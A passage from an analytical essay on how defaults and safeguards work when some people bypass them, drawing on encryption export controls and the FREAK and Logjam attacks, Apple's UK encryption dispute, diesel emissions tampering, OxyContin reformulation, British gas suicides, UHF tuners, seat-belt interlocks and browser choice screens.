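These surveys show that a determined buyer had plenty of choice, but not how many people used any of the products. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products comparable in quality with American ones on average. The National Research Council's committee, however, had read the brochures and manuals of several foreign products and found elementary mistakes. One British program, for example, accepted a key one character long. American products were not reliably better. In under two hours, a reviewer with no training in cryptography had opened files protected by four of eight popular American programs.

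The best evidence that customers moved to foreign suppliers concerns banks. Hoffman and colleagues quote an official advisory committee on Brokat, a German company that started by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market for internet banking software. Banks were careful and had a great deal to lose, whereas most people who browsed the web from home had no such reason to look for another supplier.

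### The weak modes that stayed behind

On 14 January 2000 the United States replaced most of the restrictions. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), companies now had to submit products for review before sale and report on exports afterwards, and the government kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces. Netscape and Microsoft were soon supplying 128-bit browsers worldwide. But the controls had done more than delay the spread of strong encryption.

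Many web servers could still use the old export methods after the rules changed. When a browser opens a secure connection, it lists the methods it supports and the server picks one. In the 1990s, a website that wanted foreign visitors had to accept 40-bit encryption and 512-bit public keys. Nobody had to switch these methods off later, and leaving them on seemed harmless because a modern browser and server would agree on something stronger.

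In March 2015 researchers at INRIA and Microsoft announced an attack they called FREAK, which turned the old modes against modern browsers. It worked like this:

1. A browser asks a website for a connection that uses ordinary, strong RSA, a common type of public-key encryption.
2. An attacker between them, perhaps someone who controls a café's Wi-Fi, changes the request so that it asks for the export version.
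3. The server still supports that version and sends back a 512-bit public key.
4. The browser did not ask for a weak key but accepts it anyway, because of a programming error.
5. The attacker breaks the weak key, uses it to recover the secret that protects the connection, and can then read or alter what passes between the browser and the site.

Breaking a 512-bit key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers kept using the same weak key until someone restarted them, so an attacker could break it once and use the result for days or weeks.

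Logjam, which David Adrian and colleagues announced that May, did the same to Diffie–Hellman, a method that lets two computers agree on a secret over a public line. This time the flaw was in the design of the secure connection protocol. The server signed the numbers it sent but not the choice of method, so the browser could not tell that an attacker had substituted the export version. Most servers also used the same few published primes in these calculations. After a week of advance computation on the prime used by 82 percent of the vulnerable servers, Adrian and colleagues could break an individual connection to one of those servers in about a minute.

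Researchers at the University of Michigan scanned the web for affected sites. When the FREAK attack was published, about 37 percent of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trusted would still supply a weak RSA key. Among the million most popular domains, the share was about 12 percent. Of the secure sites in the top million, 8.4 percent accepted the export version that Logjam exploited.

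The weak encryption modes outlasted the rule that created them by fifteen years, in a server setting that hardly anyone looked at. Most users got strong encryption by default again soon after 2000, and two modern machines used a weak mode only when someone attacked their connection. The FREAK attack also depended on a browser bug, so the export controls were only part of its cause.

The scans measured how many sites were vulnerable. No one has shown publicly that criminals used either attack on a large scale, and nobody knows how much harm followed, if any. The controls were meant to help America read the messages of foreign governments and other intelligence targets, but the more capable of those had their own encryption even in 1996. In 2015 the weak modes mostly endangered ordinary people who were shopping or logging in, many of them American. The NSA's public website was also vulnerable.

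Lessig's claim that an incomplete control can still be effective holds up fairly well for the 1990s, when most people used weak encryption or none even though PGP was free. But a default can reach most people without doing them any good. The controls could work on ordinary users only by making them less secure, and part of that weakness remained after the government had given up whatever intelligence it gained.

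### Strong encryption becomes the default

In September 2014 Apple released an iPhone operating system that tied most of the data on a phone to the owner's passcode, so that Apple could no longer extract it for the police. Google announced the same month that new Android phones would encrypt their contents by default, which had been optional since 2011. In April 2016 WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for its billion users, so that only the people in a conversation could decrypt it.

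Baker had warned of almost exactly this, and the police raised much the same objections. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said in an October 2014 speech that encryption was nothing new but that the recent default settings made the problem markedly worse. The Manhattan district attorney's office reported that in just over a year it had been unable to search about 111 iPhones running the new software, despite having warrants. The suspects had needed only an up-to-date phone and a passcode. This gives some support to Baker's view of criminals, though the count does not measure how many cases failed as a result.

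These defaults were also much more secure than the ones officials had wanted. Apple and WhatsApp advertised encryption as a reason to use their products, so they did not want to discourage its use, and users hardly notice it.

### The British order to Apple

The British government's dispute with Apple concerns Advanced Data Protection, a feature that is off by default. Without it, Apple encrypts iCloud backups and photos but keeps the keys in its own data centres, so it can open them when it receives a lawful demand. With it, the keys exist only on the user's devices and Apple cannot read the data. Before turning it on, the user must set up a recovery contact or a recovery key, because Apple will no longer be able to help if they lose access.

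In early 2025 newspapers reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read iCloud accounts. The order was a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from Britain that February, but said that 15 other categories of iCloud data would stay end-to-end encrypted by default. According to The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*, Apple had in effect complied by withdrawing the feature.

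The first notice reportedly covered users outside Britain, which drew protests from American politicians, including President Trump. The government reportedly withdrew it and issued another that people following the case believe applies only to Britain. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* reported in October 2025 that Apple's first legal challenge had ended and that the feature was still unavailable. Apple then brought a second complaint, first reported by the Financial Times. In August, Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group with its own case against the government, described the complaint as a challenge to the Home Secretary's power to issue such notices.

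On 19 November 2026, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that the British government had given Apple a notice. According to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), the judges rejected the claim that merely confirming this would damage national security. A government spokesperson replied that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so".

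The order leaves most British users' protection unchanged, because Apple can already open their backups by default. It removes an option from people who took some trouble to protect their privacy, and Apple has not published how many there were. A determined criminal can still avoid iCloud or encrypt files before uploading them. The government's best argument is again Baker's, that changing a setting on an iPhone is much easier than assembling a secure system. Martin recalls a 2018 essay in which technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued that criminals would not simply switch services if they learned the authorities could get access. Some surely would not, but people who had sought stronger protection seem more likely than most to switch. The order may matter more in the future, if it stops Apple from making the stronger setting the default in Britain.

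The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. One issue is whether the Act allows the government to control which security features a company offers at all. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, reports that as of 21 November new users in Britain still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection. Existing users would eventually have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but had no deadline yet.

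## How a few who bypass a rule can undo it

The export controls on encryption affected most ordinary users but missed many of the foreign governments whose messages American intelligence most wanted to read. When some people get around a rule, how much good it still does depends on how many of them there are and how much harm each one causes.

Let *b* be the share of users who bypass the safeguard. Let *m* be the harm each of them did before the rule, compared with an ordinary user, whose harm counts as 1. Let *r* be the fraction by which the rule cuts harm among everyone else. Then

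harm before the rule = (1 − *b*) + *bm*

harm after the rule = (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*) + *bm*

The difference between the two is *r*(1 − *b*), so

fall in total harm = *r*(1 − *b*) ÷ (1 − *b* + *bm*)

Suppose a safeguard removes 90 percent of the harm among those who keep it, and 5 percent of users bypass it.

| Harm per bypasser before the rule (*m*) | Bypassers' share of all harm before the rule | Fall in total harm |
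|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 86% |
| 10 | 34% | 59% |
| 100 | 84% | 14% |

The safeguard and the number of people avoiding it are the same in every row. The rule loses little of its effect if those people each do the usual amount of harm. But if each does 100 times as much, as may be true of some deliberate misuse of AI, they were already causing most of the harm, so the rule prevents little of the total.

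The overdraft customers whom banks steered out of a protective default tended to be the ones who paid the most fees, so their *m* was well above 1.

### Diesel pickups without their pollution controls

American manufacturers fit diesel pickups with filters, catalysts and software that clean the exhaust. Some owners have this equipment removed to get more power or better mileage, or to avoid paying for its upkeep. The usual tool is a "delete tune", a software file that reprograms the engine to run without the equipment and keeps the warning light off. The Clean Air Act forbids removing the equipment and selling tools to do so.

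The Environmental Protection Agency's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates that owners removed the emissions controls from 557,478 of the heavier diesel pickups between 2009 and 2019. The estimate draws on evidence from the agency's enforcement investigations, including the sales records of 26 companies. The altered trucks equaled about 15 percent of the trucks in this class that dated from 2003 or later and were on the road in 2016. Over their remaining lives, they would emit an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs and help form smog.

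The 15 percent is a rough figure. Sales records confirmed 352,109 of the trucks, or 9 percent, and the staff extrapolated the rest by assuming that the distributors they had data for made a quarter, a half or three-quarters of a product's sales. However, they had no data for 12 known product lines, and they left out trucks whose owners had changed the software but kept the equipment working. EPA said it was not estimating how common tampering was nationwide.

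In tests, trucks without controls emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxide as trucks with them. The formula's *m* compares people before the rule, when nobody's truck had controls, so these ratios can't be used for it. An altered truck emitted about eight to ten grams per mile, roughly what diesel pickups emitted in the 1980s. Its owner had only gone back to the old level of pollution. Unless these owners drive much more than others, their *m* is close to 1.

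This makes a large difference to how well the rule appears to work. Suppose, for illustration, that controls cut a truck's emissions by 97 percent and that 15 percent of owners remove them. If all the trucks together emitted 100 units before the rule, then afterwards

- the owners who keep the controls emit 85 × 0.03 = 2.55 units,
- the owners who remove them emit 15 units,
- and the total is 17.55 units.

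The 15 percent of trucks that were altered now cause about 85 percent of the remaining pollution, yet total pollution is still about 82 percent lower than it would be with no controls. Someone who heard only the first figure would probably conclude that the rule had failed. EPA also calculated that the altered trucks had the same effect on pollution as adding more than 9 million trucks with working controls. That number is large partly because a truck with working controls emits so little, and it would be even larger if the controls improved.

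In the example, tampering still makes total pollution nearly six times what it would be if everyone kept the controls. Persuading one in ten of the tampering owners to restore them would remove about 1.5 units, more than the 1.3 units removed by halving emissions from all the trucks that kept theirs. Once a safeguard works well, stopping people from removing it can achieve more than making it stricter.

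The EPA mostly pursued the companies that made and sold the tools. In the few years up to late 2020, it resolved more than 70 civil cases covering over a million devices. *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel 'defeat devices' raise pollution concern* (Reichley, 2026) describes a business whose owner disabled truck software remotely from his home. He charged up to $4,500 a truck and took in $4.3 million over two years, which implies at least 950 trucks.

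The federal government has since backed away from criminal enforcement. In November 2025 President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison for disabling controls. In January 2026 the Justice Department told prosecutors to stop bringing criminal cases and drop the pending ones. According to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*, this could affect more than a dozen prosecutions and more than 20 investigations. The department had adopted a defence argument that tampering with a truck's diagnostic software is only a civil offence, although EPA's career lawyers disagreed. Trump pardoned nine more people in July, as Guillén (2026) reported in *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics*.

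Tampering remains illegal, and National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) warned companies that it could still cost them a lot. In 2020 the maximum civil penalty was $48,192 for each truck that a manufacturer or dealer tampered with. The change in enforcement did not alter the standards for new trucks, so they will still leave the factory with emissions controls. But more owners may remove those controls if sellers are less afraid of prosecution.

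In July 2026, EPA separately proposed weakening a safeguard in larger trucks. Their exhaust systems need a fluid that breaks down nitrogen oxides, and if it runs out, the engine's software slows the truck until the driver adds more. The proposal would end this slowdown, which Wolfe (2026), in *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*, called troublesome. The rule was still not final in mid-November, according to Clark (2026), in *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*.

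In NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), environmental groups estimated that total nitrogen oxide emissions from heavy trucks between 2027 and 2055 could be up to 38 percent higher if only 2 percent of the trucks ran without the fluid. The 38 percent figure implies that a truck without fluid emits about 20 times as much as one with it. The groups oppose the proposal, and 38 percent is the top of their range, but they are right that a few dirty trucks can raise the total sharply when nearly all the others are clean.

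### When one person does the work for everyone

Few truck owners could write a delete tune, but they only need to buy one. This is a packaged bypass, in which a few skilled people work out how to defeat the safeguard and turn the method into a tool anyone can use. It increases *b* without making the public any more skilled.

In 2002, four engineers at Microsoft explained why this is so hard to stop for films, music and software. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the ways people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. They made three assumptions:

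1. Some users will be able to get any widely distributed item in a form they can copy.
2. People will copy things if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link those people to one another.

If all three are true, once one expert removes the copy protection from a film, everyone else can copy the unprotected version. Biddle and colleagues also asked whether the knowledge gained from breaking one person's copy would let everyone else break theirs. They called a system with this weakness "break once, break everywhere", and their main example was DVD encryption.

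Film studios encrypted DVDs so that only licensed players could show them. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, published DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. He and two anonymous collaborators had used a key that the maker of one licensed player had failed to hide properly. The keys were only 40 bits long, like those in exported American browsers, and within weeks a programmer had shown how to recover them without using a player. American courts ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to stop distributing the program, but the code had already spread to websites, newsgroups and T-shirts.

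The number of ordinary people who used such tools is harder to establish. By 2007 there were more than 50 programs for copying protected DVDs, according to a New York Times post preserved on the VideoHelp Forum. The research company NPD monitored the computers of 12,000 Americans that year. TechSpot's *DVD copying not as high as expected* reported that only about 1.5 percent of them had such a program, and that two-thirds of those, or about 1 percent of the sample, had used it in the first quarter.

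Other measurements were much higher. Futuresource Consulting's *Downloading & Home Copying Consumer Research Findings June 2007* (2007) reported an online survey in which just over a quarter of American and British consumers had copied a DVD. But they used analogue methods about as often as digital ones, and recording a film from a player's video output doesn't require decrypting the disc. The figure reached about a third in 2008, but the Los Angeles Times (2008) pointed out that a maker of anti-copying technology had paid for the research and that people mostly copied discs they owned. PC Pitstop, a website that tests visitors' computers, found copying software on about 15 percent of them, but people who seek out such tests are probably more technical than average.

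NPD's figure is the best guide to the use of these programs on home computers because it comes from monitoring, not from people's memories or from visitors to a website, though it may miss copying on other devices. Even PC Pitstop's much higher figure suggests that most people never installed the software, although it was easy to find.

For films, though, the number of people who used the tool understates the damage. Techdirt's *Duh* (2007) discussed research showing that people were much more likely to get a pirated film from a file-sharing network than by copying a DVD. Someone who downloads a film doesn't need to know that DeCSS exists. Measuring *b* here means counting everyone who receives an unprotected copy, and one person with DeCSS can supply them all.

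Trucks are different because each one needs its own alteration. Sellers of illegal delete tunes also usually lock each file to a single vehicle so that buyers can't pass it on. This keeps the price up and slows the spread of the bypass. It also helped EPA estimate the number of altered trucks from sales.

Governments and companies can also make an existing packaged bypass less convenient. Biddle and colleagues noted that lawsuits had shut down central music servers and Napster, an early file-sharing service that depended on a central index. Gnutella had no central index, but a tiny fraction of its computers supplied most of the files, so copyright holders had only a few targets to pursue. Biddle and colleagues still expected groups of friends to keep exchanging copies even if every large network closed. Such measures can't erase the knowledge of how to break a protected product, but they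 can keep the average person using it for longer.

### When people move to something worse

So far, the arithmetic has assumed that people who avoid a rule go on doing as much harm as before. They may do more if the rule drives them to a worse product, or less if they find nothing as harmful. Let *d* be the harm each of them does afterwards as a multiple of what he or she did before. Then

fall in total harm = [*r*(1 − *b*) + *bm*(1 − *d*)] ÷ (1 − *b* + *bm*)

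When *d* is 1, this formula reduces to the earlier one. With *r* at 0.9, *b* at 0.05 and *m* at 10, the rule cuts harm by 59 percent if the bypassers' behaviour stays the same. If the substitute is twice as harmful, the cut shrinks to about 24 percent. If it is three times as harmful, total harm rises by 10 percent, even though 95 percent of people are much safer.

The reformulation of the painkiller OxyContin is the best-known case of displacement making a safeguard backfire. OxyContin releases an opioid slowly, but people who misused it could crush the original pill to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a pill that was much harder to crush. Patients received the new version by default, and pharmacies soon had no other version to sell.

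Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states because drug markets were changing in too many ways for a simple before-and-after comparison of deaths to prove much. They used a national survey to find where OxyContin misuse had been most common before 2010, since the new pill should have had the largest effect there. Misuse fell most in those states, but heroin deaths also rose most. The economists attributed up to 80 percent of the threefold national increase in heroin deaths after 2010 to the new pill, and found little evidence that it had reduced overdose deaths overall.

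Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) used timing as well as geography in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb the following month. The increase was larger in places where heroin and prescription opioids had already been easier to get. They concluded that each opioid death the reformulated pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

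Interviews with people entering treatment for opioid dependence support this. In a 2012 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Cicero, Ellis and Surratt found that users bypassed the new version of OxyContin much more often by switching drugs than by altering the pill. Among those who had used both versions, two-thirds had switched to another opioid, most often heroin, while about a quarter had found a way to defeat the new one.

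Later studies differ on how much of this the new pill caused. In *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, Powell and Pacula (2021) followed the states for longer. They found that states with more OxyContin misuse before 2010 later had larger increases in deaths from fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, and in total overdose deaths. They argued that the new pill had helped illegal drug markets grow.

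Zhang and Guth (2021), by contrast, argued in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* that earlier researchers had overlooked generic oxycodone, which contains the same drug. Using detailed sales records, they found that people had moved from OxyContin to the generic pills, and that the new formulation had no overall effect on deaths from opioids or heroin. In their account, it was generic oxycodone that led people towards heroin. Other events also complicate the comparison between states. Heroin use was rising before 2010, and Florida was closing clinics that had supplied opioids to buyers from much of the eastern United States.

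The 80 percent estimate is therefore much less certain than the finding that many people switched. Even Zhang and Guth, who reject the direct link to heroin, think users replaced OxyContin with something else. The new pill may also have kept some people from starting to misuse opioids, a benefit that would build up slowly and be missed by studies of existing users. But none of these studies shows the large fall in deaths one might expect from the fall in OxyContin misuse.

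### When most people do not move

The change in Britain's gas supply had the opposite result. Until the 1960s, the gas in most British homes came from coal and contained poisonous carbon monoxide. Gas was then the most common means of suicide. The gas industry gradually moved to cheaper processes that produced less carbon monoxide, and later to natural gas, which contains none. It did this for commercial reasons, and no suicide prevention law required it. Households received the safer gas automatically and could not keep the old supply.

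*The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that 5,714 people died by suicide in England and Wales in 1963, 2,368 of them by household gas. In 1975 the total was 3,693, including 23 by gas. Suicides by gas therefore fell by 2,345, while those by all other means rose by 324. If all the additional deaths were of people who would otherwise have used gas, substitution offset about 14 percent of the fall in gas suicides.

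That calculation assumes that other suicides would otherwise have stayed level, which nobody can know. In *The Coal Gas Story*, Kreitman (1976) looked more closely at the timing and at different groups in the United Kingdom from 1960 to 1971. Suicides by gas fell among men and women in every age group as the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell. Suicides by other means rose in some groups, but not enough to cancel the decline.

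Other explanations for the decline have less support. Some people credited the Samaritans, a charity that offers emotional support by telephone, which was expanding at the time. But Jennings, Barraclough and Moss (1978) found no difference in how suicide rates changed between similar towns with and without a Samaritans branch. Suicide was increasing in most other European countries during these years, so a general improvement across the continent cannot explain the British fall.

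However, Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel (2000) found that among younger men in England and Wales, a rise in suicides by other methods offset part of the benefit. The Netherlands also changed to safer gas, but total suicides there did not fall by a comparable amount. Gas had accounted for a smaller share of Dutch suicides, so there was less to gain and other trends could more easily hide an effect. The British result is strong evidence that removing a common means can save many lives, but its rate of substitution does not apply to every country or group.

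### What decides where people go

A major difference between the two cases is how long the demand lasts. Someone dependent on opioids wants the drug again within hours and goes into withdrawal without it, so if one source disappears, they have a reason to look for another every day. A suicidal crisis is often brief, and many people who survive one do not later die by suicide. An obstacle that lasts through the crisis can prevent a death, while the same delay would only postpone an opioid user's next purchase.

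It also matters how easily people can get a substitute. Someone who could no longer misuse OxyContin could often get generic pills or heroin, and heroin deaths grew fastest where heroin had already been easier to find. By contrast, the old household gas was already in the home, and many people had nothing else as close at hand.

People who switch to a substitute make a rule less effective, or even counterproductive if the substitute is harmful enough. A legal pill contains a known dose, whereas heroin varies in strength and may contain fentanyl, so *d* was probably above 1 for many people who switched to heroin. A truck whose owner removes its emissions controls pollutes about as much as it would have without the rule, so *d* is near 1. For household gas, *d* was probably below 1 even among people who sought another means of suicide, because many attempts by other means were not fatal.

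A regulator can investigate some of this before acting, by asking users what they would do or changing a product in a few places. But a short trial could miss a response from suppliers. Nobody stood to gain from bringing the old household gas back, but if Powell and Pacula are right, OxyContin users who turned to illegal drugs gave dealers a reason to expand, which made those drugs easier for others to find.

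## What makes a default outlast the rule or the firm that set it

The argument from defaults also says that the effect lasts, which can mean several things. A default that survives years of complaints while its rule is in force may disappear within months of the rule's repeal. If it survives repeal because nobody bothers to change it, it may still disappear when a new firm takes over the market with a different product.

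### What could hold a default in place

Firms often keep a feature they have paid to design. The money already spent is not a good reason to keep it, but removing it would mean paying for more design and testing. This protects the feature only if keeping it costs less than removing it. Old code that needs no maintenance can stay in a program for decades, but a part that adds $10 to the cost of every unit gives the maker an ongoing reason to drop it.

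A default can also last because other equipment comes to rely on it. Web servers kept accepting weak export encryption until 2015, partly because they had once needed it to connect with foreign browsers.

A firm that sells one version everywhere will keep a feature as long as any important market requires it. Users form habits around what they have, so going back to the old product would feel like a loss. Rivals may copy the leader because customers expect the same features or because copying is cheaper than designing. An AI developer can copy a leader unintentionally by training its model on that leader's outputs.

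### One product for every market

People usually credit the term "California effect" to the political scientist David Vogel. In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, Vogel claimed that firms already meeting strict standards in one place had a reason to lobby for the same standards elsewhere. Most people now repeat a different version, in which California is such a large market that carmakers build every car to its strict emission standards. Frankenreiter points out in *Cost-Based California Effects* that Vogel did not say this.

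How long a default lasts depends on which version applies. Carmakers that build to California's standard only to save the cost of a second design can stop when California changes its law, but if their lobbying has produced similar laws in other places, those laws stay in force whatever California does.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, applied the idea to the European Union. A shorter version, Bradford's *Exporting Standards* (2014), sets out what a government needs if it is to set rules for the world through the market alone:

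1. It has a large domestic market, so foreign firms can't afford to leave.
2. It has the institutions to write and enforce detailed rules.
3. It is willing to adopt strict rules.
4. It regulates something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can go to another country.
5. Firms find it illegal, technically impossible or too expensive to keep different standards for different markets. Bradford calls such products or conduct "non-divisible".

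When all five conditions hold, firms follow the European rule everywhere, which Bradford calls the de facto Brussels effect. Exporters may then press their own governments to adopt the same rule, so that competitors who sell only at home bear the cost too. If they succeed, that is the de jure Brussels effect. Bradford thinks this second step often doesn't happen, so many of these worldwide defaults still depend on the European law that started them.

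The main criticism of the Brussels effect is that firms can divide their products more easily than the theory suggests. Frankenreiter tested this on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in 2018. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week for about two years, starting in November 2017. Most of the American services that changed their policies limited at least some of the new protections to Europeans, although commentators had taken Google's and Facebook's announcements of worldwide policies as proof of the Brussels effect. Only a small minority adopted the European standard for everyone, and Frankenreiter concluded that the cost of running two systems was probably not their main reason.

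Companies may not do what their privacy policies promise, but measurements of the websites themselves show the same pattern. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* describes a study in which researchers visited 525 popular websites from computers in ten places around the world. On the same sites, visits from Germany and Spain led to about half as many connections to trackers as visits from elsewhere.

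Bradford's reasoning still holds despite this criticism, since she made non-divisibility a condition, but the condition seems to hold less often online. A carmaker needs another design and production run to make a second version, while a website can check where a visitor is and load different code. In the 1990s, the cost of selling and supporting two versions led American software companies to weaken encryption at home as well as abroad. That cost matters much less to online services.

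### The television tuner that few people wanted

In 1952, the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters, opened 70 new television channels in the ultra-high frequency (UHF) band. Most existing sets could receive only the 12 older channels, in the very-high frequency band. UHF offered so little to watch that few people would pay more for a set that received it, and the stations had too few viewers to sell enough advertising. The number of commercial UHF stations fell from 121 at the start of 1954 to 75 in 1960.

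Congress broke this circle in July 1962 by letting the FCC require every new set to receive both bands. The FCC applied the requirement to sets shipped after April 1964. According to Webbink, in *The Impact of UHF Promotion*, fewer than 10 percent of the sets sold between 1959 and 1961 could receive UHF. His figures show how the law changed what people had at home:

| Year | Television homes with a UHF set | Commercial UHF stations in January |
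|---|---|---|
| 1962 | about 7% | 83 |
| 1964 | 9.6% | 88 |
| 1966 | 27.6% | 99 |
| 1967 | 42.1% | 118 |
| 1969 | 54.9% | 168 |

The law applied only to new sets, so the share rose as people replaced old ones and took about five years to pass half. By January 1970 there were 182 commercial UHF stations, more than twice as many as in 1964. Educational UHF stations had increased from 32 to 105.

Webbink, an economist writing in 1970, doubted the tuner requirement had achieved much. VHF channels were running out, with 508 of the 551 commercial ones already in use, so many new stations would have had to use UHF anyway. The number of profitable UHF stations rose from 43 in 1962 to 53 in 1968, but their share of the total fell. Webbink estimated that the tuner added at least $10 to the price of a set and that buyers had paid at least $550 million by 1968, or about $6 million for each new station.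 A small black-and-white station cost about $300,000 to build.

His judgment of the cost seems fair, but he made it early, as he acknowledged. He cited a forecast that even in 1980 there would be too few stations and viewers to support a fourth national network. Fox started in 1986, and many of the stations that carried it were on UHF. Fox could reach those stations' viewers because nearly every home by then had a set with a UHF tuner.

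The tuner lasted in part because owners had no reason to remove it. They had already paid for it, and it did not interfere with the channels they watched. Manufacturers had a reason to leave it out, since by Webbink's figures this would have saved their customers $85 million to $110 million a year. Sunk design costs would hardly have stopped them in the 1960s, when few viewers would have missed the tuner, but the law did, and it remains in force. In 2002 the FCC used the same law to require digital tuners. The case shows that a default can last for decades under a standing rule and that broadcasters can come to depend on it, but nobody has tested whether the default would survive the rule's repeal.

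### The seat belt interlock

American drivers got rid of another built-in feature, the seat-belt ignition interlock, almost at once. From August 1973 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required it in new cars that lacked automatic protection such as airbags. The engine would not start until the driver and any front passenger had fastened their belts. Drivers had silenced an earlier warning buzzer by leaving the belt buckled behind them or tying a knot in it, so the new system checked that they sat down before fastening the belt.

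The seat belt interlock worked at first. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes a survey at 138 sites in and around six American cities. Observers saw 59 percent of drivers wearing belts in 1974 cars, which had the interlock, and 28 percent in 1973 cars, which had only the buzzer. A federal study in 19 cities put the figure for 1974 cars at about 67 percent.

Many owners then disconnected the interlock. In some cars this only required unplugging a connector, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. In *Auto Seat Belts*, the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly cited a finding by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that 41 percent of drivers of 1974 cars had bypassed the system, and admitted she was one of them. The six-city survey found the same share not wearing belts, so the two figures may come from the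 same observations.

Automotive Fleet reported a later survey in which 29.2 percent of people driving 1974 cars wore seat belts, compared with 21.1 percent of those driving 1976 cars, which had no interlock. Comparing surveys from different places is risky, but most of the original gain had apparently disappeared. The interlock had little chance to create a habit among people who disconnected it.

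Before the rule took effect, researchers fitted rental cars with different systems. Drivers wore belts on 56 percent of trips with the interlock and on about half of trips with only a light and buzzer, a difference that was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car. Renters have less reason to tamper with a car than its owner does, so these short trials probably made both systems seem more effective than they were.

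Congress ended the seat-belt interlock requirement in 1974, about a year after it began. It also barred NHTSA from requiring any buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds, and let owners and dealers remove interlocks already installed. The short reminder that replaced them had almost no effect on belt use. In tests with rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1 percent of drivers with the reminder wore belts, compared with 12.8 percent of those without it.

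The reaction against the interlock long outlasted the device itself. The Transportation Research Board recounts that in 1999 NHTSA refused a petition for stronger reminders because it still had no power to require them. State laws that made drivers wear belts did far more to raise belt use. New York passed the first in 1984, and the share of people wearing belts nationwide rose from 14 percent that year to 62 percent in 1992. Ford voluntarily began fitting a more persistent chime in some of its 2000 models, and NHTSA urged other carmakers to copy it.

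A firm can also withdraw a default that no law requires, even without pressure from users. In January 2025 the drone maker DJI stopped blocking flights near American airports and other sensitive sites and instead showed warnings that pilots could dismiss.

### Microsoft's browser screen

Regulators sometimes try to weaken a default by making people choose. In December 2009 Microsoft settled a European competition case by promising to show a list of browsers to Windows users who had its own Internet Explorer as their default. The list first appeared in March 2010, and Microsoft had promised to keep showing it until 2014.

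The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2013) called the screen very successful and reported that people had downloaded 84 million browsers through it by that November. But Internet Explorer was losing users worldwide. *Active Choice vs. Inertia* (Vasquez Duque, 2023) compared Europe with rich countries that had no screen, and found that the screen had reduced Internet Explorer's share by only about 1.4 to 2 percentage points. Many people who used the screen must have either been leaving Internet Explorer anyway or gone back to it later.

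In February 2011, Microsoft released a Windows 7 update that omitted the browser choice screen. The European Commission found that some 15 million people missed the screen between May 2011 and July 2012, the period it counted. In March 2013, it fined Microsoft €561 million, its first fine for breaking a promise of this kind. Shoppers could easily have spotted a television without a UHF tuner, but a missing screen is much harder to notice because most people who should have seen it don't know they should have.

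Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said it lost 6 to 9 million downloads while the browser choice screen was missing, according to Computerworld's *Microsoft's browser choice error may have cost Firefox 9 million downloads*. Given the Commission's figure of 15 million users, Mozilla's estimate implies that about half of them would have downloaded Firefox from a list of competing browsers, which is hard to believe.

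Market shares are also inconclusive. According to CIO's *Microsoft browser ballot screw up cost Firefox 9M downloads*, Firefox lost 7.5 points of its European share from March 2011 to June 2012, compared with 2.3 points in the previous 16 months. Once the screen returned, Firefox's losses slowed from nearly half a point a month to three-tenths of a point. The timing suggests the screen had some effect. But the 15 million people who missed it were too small a share of Europe's internet users to account for most of the 7.5-point fall, and Google's Chrome was growing quickly in the same period.

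### Choice screens on phones

The European Union tried again with the Digital Markets Act, which since March 2024 has required Apple and Google to show browser choice screens on phones. In *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) compared the number of daily Firefox users in the 27 EU countries with the number in 43 others. Starting 15 months after the rule took effect, Firefox use was 113 percent higher on Apple devices, and 12 percent higher on Android, than they would have expected without the rule. Mozilla employs two of the seven researchers and supplied the data.

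The gap probably reflects how each company introduced its screen. Apple showed it to existing users when they opened Safari, its own browser. In a later version, Apple removed the "Not Now" button, and a newly downloaded browser took Safari's place in the row of icons at the bottom of the home screen. Google mainly showed its screen on new or reset phones, and Chrome usually kept its place on the home screen even if the user picked another browser.

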